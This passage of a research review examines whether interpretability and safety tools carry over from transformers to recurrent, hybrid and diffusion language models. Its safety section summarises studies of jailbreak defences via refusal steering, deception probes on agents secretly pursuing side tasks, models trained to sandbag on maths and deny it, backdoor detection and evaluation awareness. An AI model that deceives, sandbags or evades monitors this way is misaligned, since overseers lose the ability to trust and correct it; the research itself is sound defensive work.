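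B enters layer 17's state one token after it appears. Patching the input to that state at B itself changed the score by at most 0.01, while patching it at the next token lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. The delay comes from the convolution, which still has access to both A and B at the token after B and merges them into one input to the state. Changing either A or B before the convolution removed most of the effect. When A appears again, layer 17 uses the stored pair to retrieve B.

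Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is reasonable if the algorithm is described broadly as "store the pair AB, then use A to retrieve B". But Mamba stores and retrieves the pair within one layer, and B enters the state one token late. The convolution could in principle write the pair at B, and nobody knows why this happens one token later. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on the missing-name task, which agrees with what Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in the larger Mamba.

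Patching transferred to Mamba even though the transformer's detailed circuit diagram did not. If a researcher had followed that diagram and patched layer 17's state input only at B, the change of 0.01 would have wrongly suggested that the layer does not use B. Wang and colleagues got the right answer because they also patched the neighbouring positions.

### The same test can reveal different mechanisms

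Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, made this distinction much clearer by training small models of seven architectures on the same synthetic task. In a short version of the task, the input is "K 4 M 7 P 2 M" and the answer is 7, because the final M is the query and 7 is the value paired with the key M earlier in the sequence. The real sequences had 32 key-value pairs.

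The team corrupted the key, which usually destroyed the answer, then restored the clean vector at one token as it entered the second layer. If restoring it at the value works, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as in ordinary induction. If restoring it at the query works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. At the largest model size, the average probabilities of the right answer were:

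| Architecture | No intervention | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute than standard attention, and DeltaNet is a recurrent design. The same intervention works on all four architectures and shows that they solve the task in two ways.

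Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task reasonably well, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the *next* key, the token just after the value. This is the same one-token delay, in models not trained on natural language.

But Mamba does not always use this mechanism. Without its convolution, Mamba failed on the original task but could still learn a second task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. It then used two-layer induction, much like a transformer. The mechanism therefore depends on the task and on the convolution, a small component of the layer, as well as on the choice between attention and recurrence.

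Some apparent effects of architecture may also come from training settings that suit one design better than another. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) added a short convolution to very small, single-layer recurrent models. Recall accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 in a DeltaNet-style model and from 0.15 to 0.59 in a Mamba-2-style one. Without the convolution, a better learning rate raised the DeltaNet-style model's accuracy to 0.87, but the Mamba-2-style model's to only 0.17.

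Even moving from Mamba-1 to Mamba-2 can make a mechanism harder to locate. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied the parts of Mamba whose gates respond strongly to the start of a text. In Mamba-1, the channels with this response also had a large causal effect. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads that share a gate, and the link between response and causal effect was less clear. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, silencing the heads that specialise in the start of a text did a lot of damage and reduced its retrieval of a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to 0. But silencing another set did at least as much damage to predictions near the start of a text, although the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.

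Disturbing the gate signal used to identify the heads also changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats (the unit of prediction error), while silencing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang found no comparable overlap of causal sets in four Pythia models. A researcher who applied the Mamba-1 procedure to Mamba-2 could therefore find heads that matter and wrongly conclude that they were the whole mechanism.

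Mohan and colleagues report a similar gap between activity and function. When they compared Mamba and transformer circuits, activation similarity was 0.78 but functional similarity was only 0.23. The exact values depend on how one defines similarity, so they are less informative than the patching results.

### Does left-to-right prediction explain where models recall facts?

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason for the similarity they found. A model that reads from left to right can't fully identify "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", and later tokens may need facts about him. The end of the subject is therefore the first point where the model can usefully look up those facts. If this is right, localised recall comes from the prediction task itself, and future left-to-right architectures should show it too. That would support durability, at least for methods that depend on this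 location.

The hypothesis would be false if a left-to-right model recalled facts well without concentrating recall at the end of the subject. Localised recall in a model that doesn't read from left to right would be less decisive, since the localisation could have a different cause in that model. But it would make reading order less necessary as an explanation.

Even left-to-right transformers differ in which component they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar early feed-forward effect in GPT and Llama models, but in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more at the subject's last token. One of their tests, which severed those attention layers after restoring the rest, showed little effect, but a stronger test that blocked the layers' output supported the finding.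 These results don't contradict the hypothesis, which predicts the token and not the component. But the hypothesis is less useful for editing tools, because they have to target a component.

Masked diffusion models are a harder test. They learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using context from both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares two of them, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, with left-to-right transformers of similar size. Both kinds of model had the same early site, in the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Its effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the models were equally confident. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model and may have inherited the site, but LLaDA was trained from scratch.

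The location is shared, but the mechanism is different. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that LLaDA's first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position before the early feed-forward layers look up the fact. When the subject tokens could read only from the relation, 84% of that attention layer's effect remained. A left-to-right model can't mix the relation into the subject's position if the relation comes after the subject. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and showed the object instead, the lookup moved to the object.

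These results suggest that much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that models look up facts at the position of whatever entity is visible in the input. Left-to-right prediction may still explain why the effect is sharper in ordinary language models and why it is concentrated at the subject's last token. A model trained to predict text backwards would test this, because it would process "Michael" after "Jordan". If left-to-right prediction is the cause, recall should move to "Michael". If recall stayed at "Jordan", the cause would have to be something else, perhaps that surnames identify people better than first names do.

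## Do tools aimed at safety behaviour carry over?

Refusal is the best-tested safety behaviour outside transformers. Researchers can detect harmful requests inside recurrent models with 7 billion parameters. They can also strengthen refusal in at least some of these models if they take the steering direction from the right place. There is much less evidence on other safety tools. Deception probes work on some large hybrid models, but there are few tests of them on purely recurrent models.

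In 2024, researchers traced refusal in transformers to a single direction in the residual stream. That same year, Paulo and colleagues found that a refusal vector barely affected Mamba, possibly because their model had little refusal behaviour to amplify. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mostly used models that already refuse harmful requests. They mainly studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, a purely recurrent model, and compared it with RWKV-6 7B, the hybrid Zamba2 7B and several transformers, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

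### Carrying a harm probe from one model to another

The team first trained a probe directly on Falcon-Mamba to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar structure and wording. A classifier given only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on Falcon-Mamba's layer output scored 0.99. A harm probe on Llama scored 1.00, so the method works about as well on the recurrent model.

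A high probe score on part of a model doesn't show that the part controls refusal. A probe also scored 0.95 on the gate that decides how much each token writes to Mamba's state, but replacing the gate's values with a constant barely changed how often the model refused.

They then tested whether a probe trained on one model could work on another. They gave the same harmful and harmless prompts to both models and recorded the activations, x(i) in Llama and y(i) in Falcon-Mamba for prompt i. After rescaling each dimension to a common spread, they looked for the rotation that best turns the first set into the second:

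R = the rotation that minimises Σ ‖R · x(i) − y(i)‖²

If Llama's probe scores an activation as w · x, the carried probe scores Falcon-Mamba's activations as (R · w) · y.

A rotation can turn or mirror a space but can't stretch it, so it preserves distances and angles. Suppose three prompts form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in one model's activations. If they form the same triangle in the other model, but pointing another way, a rotation will match the two. If they form an equilateral triangle instead, no rotation will work, but a flexible linear map could stretch one triangle into the other. A good fit with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that two models arrange prompts alike.

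A flexible map between models can also produce apparent transfer by itself. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their map could turn a random direction in one model into one with a cosine similarity of 0.515 to the other model's refusal direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

With the rotation, Llama's probe scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. As a control, the team fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, pairing Llama's activations for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's for another. Llama's probe then scored 0.33, which is below chance.

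Perfect scores can hide differences, so the team also tested on one category of prompts at a time, after fitting both probes and the rotation on the other seven. Falcon-Mamba's own probe and the carried probe both averaged 0.95. In the hardest category, discrimination, the model's own probe scored 0.78 and the carried one 0.75.

The evidence does not fully support Bosco and Srinivasan's conclusion that the models share one representation of refusal, up to a rotation. Without the rescaling step, the refusal direction carried from Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 to Falcon-Mamba's own, and the one from Mistral only 0.35. With rescaling, both reached 0.998. But rescaling thousands of dimensions separately stretches the space, which a rotation does not do.

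A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million free parameters, and can turn any one direction into any other. If both models separate harmful from harmless prompts, some rotation will line up the two separations, even if the models represent harm differently in other respects. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless prompt with a different harmless one. If the probe still carried over, the original result would show little more than that both models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

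They also argue that if the map had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction, it would not struggle on the same categories as the model's probe. This seems wrong, because both probes score the same activations. If they point in nearly the same direction, they will succeed and fail on the same categories.

Whatever the models share, the direction carried over from Llama is still useful when Falcon-Mamba labels are scarce. In another test, the team used only 4 to 64 labelled Falcon-Mamba prompts, either to fit a direction from scratch or to fit a map that carried over Llama's direction, which already drew on plenty of labels. On a kind of harm absent from those prompts, the carried direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 62.8% for the direction fitted from scratch. The advantage disappeared on kinds of prompts that the labelled set included.

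This is good evidence that a fitted artefact can carry over, but only with a map between the two models. Without the map, Llama's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.01 to Falcon-Mamba's, so copying it directly would be useless.

Llama's harm probe also scored 1.00 on both RWKV-6 and Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 with mismatched pairs. The transferred direction had a causal role in refusal, although the evidence was weaker for RWKV-6 and for Zamba2's attention layers. This is evidence that the finding transfers as well as the method, since one direction has a similar role in several architectures.

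### Layer output or residual stream?

Steering methods usually take their direction from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried the layer output, F(h(l)), before the layer adds it to the stream:

u(l) = mean of F(h(l)) over harmful prompts − mean of F(h(l)) over harmless prompts

For transformers they used the output of attention alone, and for RWKV-6 the output of the time-mixing step. They scaled the direction to length 1 and added a multiple of it to strengthen refusal against a standard jailbreak, which succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. With the same steering strength in every row, the attack still succeeded at these rates:

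| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6% | 15% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The steering broke Falcon-Mamba's text, and the automated judge tends to count broken text as compliance, so the 100% doesn't mean that the model gave useful answers to harmful requests.

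It made no clear difference where the team added the direction. In Mamba this nearly follows from arithmetic, because adding the direction to a layer's output just before the sum gives the same total as adding it to the residual stream just after. The result did depend on where they estimated the direction, plausibly because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts there includes much besides refusal.

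Mixing information between tokens can't be the reason. A direction from a transformer's feed-forward output, which processes each token separately, also worked.

The residual-stream direction worked at some strengths. On Llama, a push of 5% of the activation's size reduced the attack's success rate from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent, but at 15% none of the text was coherent. The usable range was also narrow on Falcon-Mamba. On RWKV-6, by contrast, even a push four times the size of the activations left both the text and the attack's success rate largely unchanged.

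The same steering method ran on every model, but at ordinary strengths it often didn't work. This weakens the argument that a shared residual stream will keep interpretability methods useful on new architectures, because sharing the stream makes it likely that a method will run, but not that it will be effective.

### A defence that ties with a fixed refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan then turned the direction into a defence. A harm probe checks each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt, the system adds the refusal direction while the model writes. Against the same jailbreak, the results were:

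| Model | Source of the direction | Prompts | Attack success without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Layer output | 200 | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Attention output | 100 | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output | 100 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Time-mixing output | 40 | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 7B | Attention output | 100 | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 7B | Mamba output | 100 | 31.7% | 5.0% |

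The RWKV-6 result is weak. Across 40 prompts, successful attacks fell from 19 without the defence to 11 with it, and the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates overlap (33% to 63% without, 16% to 43% with). A well-known jailbreak template also stopped the RWKV-6 probe from flagging any harmful prompts.

In Zamba2, a hybrid model, the probe on the Mamba layers flagged every harmless prompt that came inside a jailbreak template, even after the team added such prompts to the probe's training data. Adding them did fix the probe on the attention layers. The only usable probe for the hybrid therefore relies on attention, the component Zamba2 shares with transformers.

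The defence also did no better than a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe flags a prompt. In a direct comparison, both stopped every attack. On harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, the model refused 46.3% of the time with steering and 47.5% with the fixed message, compared with 32.5% without a defence.

The low attack rates are therefore good evidence for the probe, but not for any practical benefit from steering. Steering does cause refusal, however. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied it to every prompt without using the probe, attacks on Falcon-Mamba succeeded just as rarely, but the model refused 86% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 12%. They present the defence as a test of the direction for this reason, rather than as an improvement on existing defences.

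### Is re-estimation enough?

They conclude more broadly that researchers can move refusal-based safety tools to a new architecture by re-estimating the refusal direction at the layer output, without rebuilding the tools. This is mostly fair for existing 7-billion-parameter models that already refuse, though it takes more trial and error than "re-estimate" suggests.

On Falcon-Mamba, the team chose which layers to steer by how well a probe could detect harm from their outputs. On Falcon3-Mamba, a second recurrent model, the same rule selected layers where steering damaged the text, so they ranked layers by the probe's score on Mamba's gate instead. On Codestral Mamba, a coding model, a probe detected harm with an AUROC of 1.00, but no steering strength produced refusals before the text broke down. The model rarely refuses even without steering, so the steering direction had little refusal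 behaviour to amplify.

Roleplay jailbreaks caused further problems. On Falcon-Mamba, steering with the refusal direction alone reduced their success rate from 81.5% to 30.0%. Also suppressing a persona direction lowered it to 17.5%, but this didn't work on RWKV-6 or Zamba2. On Mistral, a transformer, steering with the refusal direction alone raised the success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. Recurrence therefore doesn't explain all the difficulties with porting, since a method can also fail on a transformer when the attack changes.

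Refusal is unusually easy to re-estimate because harmful requests are fairly easy to label. Lies are much harder to label, and concealed goals are harder still. Similar refusal examples in the models' training data could also explain some of the resemblance.

### Which other safety tools have researchers tried?

Tests of other safety tools are unevenly spread across architectures:

| Tool | Purely recurrent models | Hybrids |
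|---|---|---|
| Harm probes and refusal steering | Several models at 7B | Zamba2 7B |
| Deception probes | Only the "Alice" and "Bob" test on Mamba 2.8B | Qwen3.5, up to 397B, and Nemotron-3 |
| Detection of hidden goals | No known test | Models based on Qwen 3.5 27B |
| Backdoor detection | No known test | Yes |
| Detection of evaluation awareness | No known test | No known test |

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant experiments on deception, though they didn't design the study to compare architectures. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant states something it has reason to believe is false. Most of the models they tested are hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families.

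One test used agents that secretly pursue a second task while doing the one their user assigned. After each action, the team inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best result was an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

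The success of these probes on the residual stream is consistent with the refusal results, because a direction can carry enough information for detection and still steer poorly when added to the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan could also detect harm from RWKV-6's residual stream with an AUROC of 1.00, even though the direction they estimated there didn't steer the model.

The deception study shows that probes can work very well on hybrid models much larger than Zamba2. It has no matched transformers, so it can't show whether recurrence makes probes somewhat less accurate.

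Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies told on instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The models mentioned the behaviour in their written reasoning, which gave the team evidence that the denials were lies.

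When the team told the original models to lie, the detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Architecture can't explain this drop, because both sets of results come from the same underlying models.

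Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these trained models and one of their own, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight. But a simpler method, which involves asking the model whether it lied and comparing the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying it, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Reading the model's internals therefore gave no clear advantage over reading its output probabilities.

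Both studies also tested for goals the researchers already knew. In a full audit, investigators would have to find an unknown goal. No such audit of a purely recurrent model appears to have been published.

Backdoor detection depends more directly on architecture. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that looks for attention heads fixed on the trigger, but a purely recurrent model has no attention heads. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, tested detection on transformers and hybrids and found that an attention-only detector can miss information carried by the recurrent state. However, the strongest backdoor was most visible in the hybrids. No test on a purely recurrent language model appears to exist. The closest is the anomaly detector that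 Paulo and colleagues tried on Mamba, but it may have been partly detecting the names in the prompts.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares several defences for masked diffusion models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best ported defence detected 54.8% of cases on average, while one designed around the models' use of masking detected 99.3%. These models aren't recurrent, but the gap shows that adapting an existing tool can be much worse than building one for the new architecture.

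The largest gap in the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) covers Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six other transformers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 models and reports similar patterns across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

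Researchers could run the same probes and steering methods on a recurrent model, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Singh and Chaudhary subtract a direction estimated from the residual stream. Even on transformers, this alone changed the model's judgement from "test" to "real use" in only 27% of cases, compared with about 70% when they also rewrote the prompt. If the method failed on Mamba, the model might still recognise tests, and the researchers might have estimated the direction in the wrong place.

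## Were the methods tested the ones most likely to succeed?

The methods tested were mostly the ones most likely to succeed. Probes, prediction lenses and steering vectors were among the first tools researchers tried on recurrent models. Each needs only a residual stream and concepts that correspond roughly to directions in it. Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, and the probe results suggest that many of their features are linear enough for these tools to work. Complete failure would have been surprising.

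Success with methods that need few features from an architecture is weak evidence about methods that need more, or about architectures that have fewer of those features. This is a good objection, but it applies to some of the experiments much more than to others.

### What each method needs

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers developed many of the current tools specifically for the residual streams, feed-forward networks and attention of transformers. A new architecture could drop any of these parts, and each tool depends on different ones:

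| Method | What it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A vector from which a simple classifier can read the property | No residual stream, unless another vector carries the same information. A probe on the residual stream can also miss memory held in a matrix state |
| Steering vector | A vector that later layers read, and a fairly consistent direction for the behaviour | No residual stream. If the model produces several tokens at once, it is also less clear when and where to steer |
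| Logit or tuned lens | Middle-layer vectors that the final decoding matrix can read, perhaps after a correction | No residual stream, or several tokens at once, which leaves no single next token to predict |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activation vectors that are roughly sums of a few directions | Memory in a matrix state, because the dictionary's vectors have the wrong shape to replace what a layer writes there |
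| Activation patching | Two runs with matching positions | Memory in a matrix state, if the researcher patches only the residual stream |
| ROME-style editing | A matrix that works as a lookup table for facts | No feed-forward network, unless another matrix can do the same job |
| Attention maps and knock-out | A separate weight for each pair of tokens | No attention weights |

All the recurrent models in these experiments have a residual stream, so none of the results shows what would happen without one.

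Attention maps are the clearest case of a tool breaking, because Mamba has no attention weights to map. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) replaces them with an influence score, calculated from Mamba's own parameters by working backwards through the text. A token scores highly if it changes the state a lot, if the change lasts, and if later outputs depend on the part of the state that changed. In three Mamba models, the score was concentrated in the middle and late layers and depended strongly on a token's position, with a bias towards recent tokens. Researchers can use it to study some of the same questions as an attention map, but it is a new tool built for state-space models.

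Barez and colleagues note that many studies judge what a model is doing by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request. That measure doesn't carry over directly to diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at a time. Researchers have started to adapt interpretability tools to these models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to them, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) deals with steering them.

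Some interpretability tools have problems even on transformers. Many recent transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Patching an activation can change which networks process the token in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the new routing.

### How much is an easy success worth?

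A made-up example shows why easy successes are weak evidence. Suppose a test such as fitting a probe has a 95% chance of success if interpretability tools are durable, and an 80% chance if they aren't:

evidence ratio = 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Someone who thought durability had a 50% chance before the test should now think it has a 54% chance. Compare this with a test that fragile tools would usually fail, with a 60% chance of success if tools are durable and a 10% chance if they aren't. The ratio is now 6:

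| Test | Success if tools are durable | Success if they aren't | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Ten easy successes would have a combined ratio of about 5.6, nearly as high as the ratio for one hard success, but only if they were independent. Probes, lenses and steering vectors all work on the same residual stream, so once one has succeeded on a model, the others are more likely to succeed too, whether or not tools in general are durable.

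The last column gives a reason to run the easy tests anyway. If probes had failed on Mamba, that would have been strong evidence against durability, and finding out would have taken little work.

The 95% figure is also too high for steering. Steering had small effects on Mamba, and refusal directions from the residual stream often failed at ordinary strengths. Steering was therefore a harder test than the objection implies, but it was also less successful.

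### A sparse autoencoder for matrix memory

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, ran a much harder kind of test, which involves replacing part of a model's recurrent memory with something a tool has learned. The main experiments use Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 hybrids. Its memory is a matrix S, which it updates at each token:

S(t) = α(t) · (I − β(t) · k(t) · k(t)ᵀ) · S(t−1) + β(t) · k(t) · v(t)ᵀ

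The first term fades the old memory and partly erases whatever the layer had stored under the current key. The second term writes the new key and value. If the key is (1, 2), the value is (3, 1) and β is 1, the layer writes

(1, 2)ᵀ · (3, 1) = [3 1; 6 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both rows are multiples of (3, 1), which makes this a rank-one matrix.

The dictionary entries of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are vectors, so they can't replace this write, which is a matrix. One workaround is to flatten the whole memory into a long list of numbers and train the autoencoder on that. But a dictionary entry might then be (3, 0, 0, 2), which unflattens to [3 0; 0 2]. No single key and value can produce this matrix, so the entry mixes at least two writes.

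Young's solution is to make every dictionary entry a rank-one matrix, a column times a row. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's memory is 128 by 128, so a flattened entry has 16,384 numbers and a rank-one entry has only 256. More importantly, a rank-one entry has the same form as one write, so a researcher can swap one for the other and observe the effect.

The test removes the model's own write at one token, inserts the most active dictionary entry at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and lets the model continue. Young then uses KL divergence, where 0 means no change, to measure how far the output probabilities move from the original. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, inserting the dictionary entry changed the output less than deleting the write did.

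Deletion is a weak comparison, since an entry can beat it and still be a poor copy. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the entry and 1.09 with deletion, a substantial improvement. In layer 1 the figures were 2.07 and 2.82, and in layer 17 they were 1.82 and 2.58, so in those two layers the entry still produced more than 70% of the divergence that deletion did.

The direction of an entry matters, since a random rank-one matrix at the same strength was usually worse than deletion. But WriteSAE's special design may not be necessary. Young also tried a flattened autoencoder, keeping only the largest rank-one part of its reconstruction, and it did equally well on Qwen3.5-0.8B (91.36%, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE on the same positions).

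Mamba-2 writes to its state by a different rule, so Young changed the form of the dictionary entries to match. On the 370-million-parameter model, these entries beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. In a smaller comparison on the same model, the matched design did beat the flattened one, by 82.9% to 76.3%.

The same test failed on three larger models:

| Model | Entry beats deletion | Alignment with the model's writes |
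|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 370M | 88.1% | 0.058 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% | 0.262 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | 48.3% | 0.997 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 45.3% | 0.180 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | 0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 0.085 |

Alignment here is the median cosine similarity between a dictionary entry and the model's own write, taken over the better-aligned group of entries. The DeltaNet figure comes from only six entries.

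Both successes are on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and all three failures are on larger ones. The models also differ in architecture, but the two Qwen models with replacement results have the same kind of recurrent layer. Poor training doesn't seem to explain the failure at 4 billion parameters, because the autoencoder for that model had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model. Young suggests that reconstructing the memory and matching individual writes become separate goals as models grow, and that training should aim directly at matching the writes.

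Alignment also falls steadily as models grow from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, although at 27 billion it is still about 60 times higher than for the unaligned entries. This decline is a worrying sign, but a much weaker one than the failed replacement, because it rests on one head at each size, from a different layer each time. Alignment also doesn't predict whether replacement works, since replacement fails in DeltaNet, where alignment is almost perfect, and succeeds in Mamba-2, where alignment is lowest.

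One of Young's appendices gives a replacement rate above 89% for all Qwen sizes. That contradicts the 48% rate at 4 billion parameters, and the results the appendix cites for the larger models measure alignment rather than replacement, so the failure should still count.

Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the memory changes a token's score. It multiplies how much of the edit survives the later fading, how well the edit matches the query that reads the memory, and how strongly the result points towards the token. The formula fits with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect), but according to the derivation, Young fitted a separate scaling factor for each combination of prompt, dictionary entry and token, which makes a good fit much easier to get. When Young used the formula to choose new edits, it got the direction of the effect right 84.6% of the time but predicted its size poorly, with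 a correlation of 0.16.

Predicting the direction was enough for some steering. Young wrote the chosen direction into Qwen3.5-0.8B's memory at three consecutive positions, using tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. These tokens then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. Less likely tokens never appeared, and the same kind of edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

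These results suggest that researchers can build tools for recurrent memory, but that the tools may depend on the exact rule a layer uses to write to that memory. Even small changes to the rule could then require reworking the tools.

### What do the residual-stream tools miss?

Another method built for the recurrent state did better. Wang and Reid's state lens estimates how small changes in the state affect the model's final vectors, averaged over 1,000 pieces of text, and uses this average to turn a state into a ranking of words. It uses no labels for the concepts it is meant to find.

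On the prompt about the Space Needle, the state lens at one middle layer of Mamba-2 gives "Seattle" the top rank from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. A matching lens on the residual stream also shows Seattle at "Needle", but doesn't show it at any layer while the model processes "its northern border". It shows the city again at the last token.

The team chose this example, and others look different. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appears in the residual stream near the end but never reaches the state lens's top 100. A test on lists of 80 words is more representative. Towards the end of the list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared in the state lens's top five at some layer of Mamba-1, compared with about 0.8 for the lens on the residual stream. For Mamba-2 the figures were 6.7 and about 0.5.

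These counts depend heavily on how much of the model the lens covers. When the team applied the state lens to only some of Mamba-1's layers, they found 0.3 words instead of 7.5. A researcher who tested only those layers would have concluded that the state held almost nothing readable.

The selection objection matters in practice because a probe on Mamba's residual stream can score well on its test set and still miss information that the model is storing for later. That information has to pass through the residual stream before it can affect the output, so a monitor that reads the stream at every token could catch it when the model uses it, but might not detect it any earlier.

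### Steering through Mamba's gate

Mohan and colleagues also designed their method around Mamba's gate, a part that transformers lack. Their design is careful in one respect, but the controls make their reported gains doubtful.

In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the researchers chose layer 20 because it seemed to act as a bottleneck: a measure of how widely a layer spreads its use of its parameters peaked sharply there. They picked the layer's activations that varied most across texts, taking this variation as a sign that the activations respond to the gate, and set each one to zero to see how much next-token accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2. They tuned these factors once for each model, on text from the Pile, and used them on every benchmark. This is a good feature of the design because it prevents them from choosing whichever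 factor happens to suit each test.

The controls are much less encouraging. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the team compared their chosen target with several alternatives:

| Steering applied to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5% |
| Chosen activations in layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Random activations in layer 20 | 67.0% |
| All activations in layer 20 equally | 61.5% |
| Low-variance activations in layer 20 | 46.5% |
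| High-variance activations in layer 20 | 33.5% |

Steering in the neighbouring layers gave 59% to 69%. The chosen target was therefore the least harmful one, but steering it did no better than not steering at all. This is hard to reconcile with the team's main results, where this model's largest gain is 17.5%, on IFEval. The team also reports the model's average gain as 23.32%, but an average can't exceed the largest gain unless the two figures use different measures.

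The random control is hard to interpret too. The procedure marked 668 of 768 activations as sensitive to the gate, so any random set of 668 would include at least 568 of them. The high-variance activations did worst, even though the team had used high variance to identify sensitive activations.

This is weak evidence for or against durability, because better benchmark scores wouldn't show that anyone can find or change a behaviour such as deception in Mamba. The team also says it is unclear whether the procedure would work on other architectures, particularly at very large sizes.

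### Were any of the transferred tools hard to transfer?

Activation patching and weight editing were harder tests than probing, and they partly succeeded. Editing worked by a lenient standard, even though Mamba lacks the matrix that ROME targets. Patching revealed the one-token delay in Mamba's version of induction. Attention knock-out transferred less well, since researchers had to replace it with a cruder intervention.

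These results deserve more weight than another successful probe. In the made-up example, they are closer to the hard row than to the easy one, although some of them don't quite count as successes. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have adapted these methods to other architectures "with varying success", which seems about right.

Starting with simple methods was also reasonable. They require few resources, and someone who can't find a concept in Mamba with a probe has little reason to search for the circuit that computes it. This order is a problem only when people treat the early successes as evidence about all of interpretability.

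A more basic reply to the objection is that a tool requiring little from an architecture is less likely to break when the architecture changes. Probes require little, so their success is weak evidence about circuit analysis, but for the same reason we can expect probes themselves to last. If the next leading architecture has a residual stream, someone will almost certainly be able to fit a probe to it.

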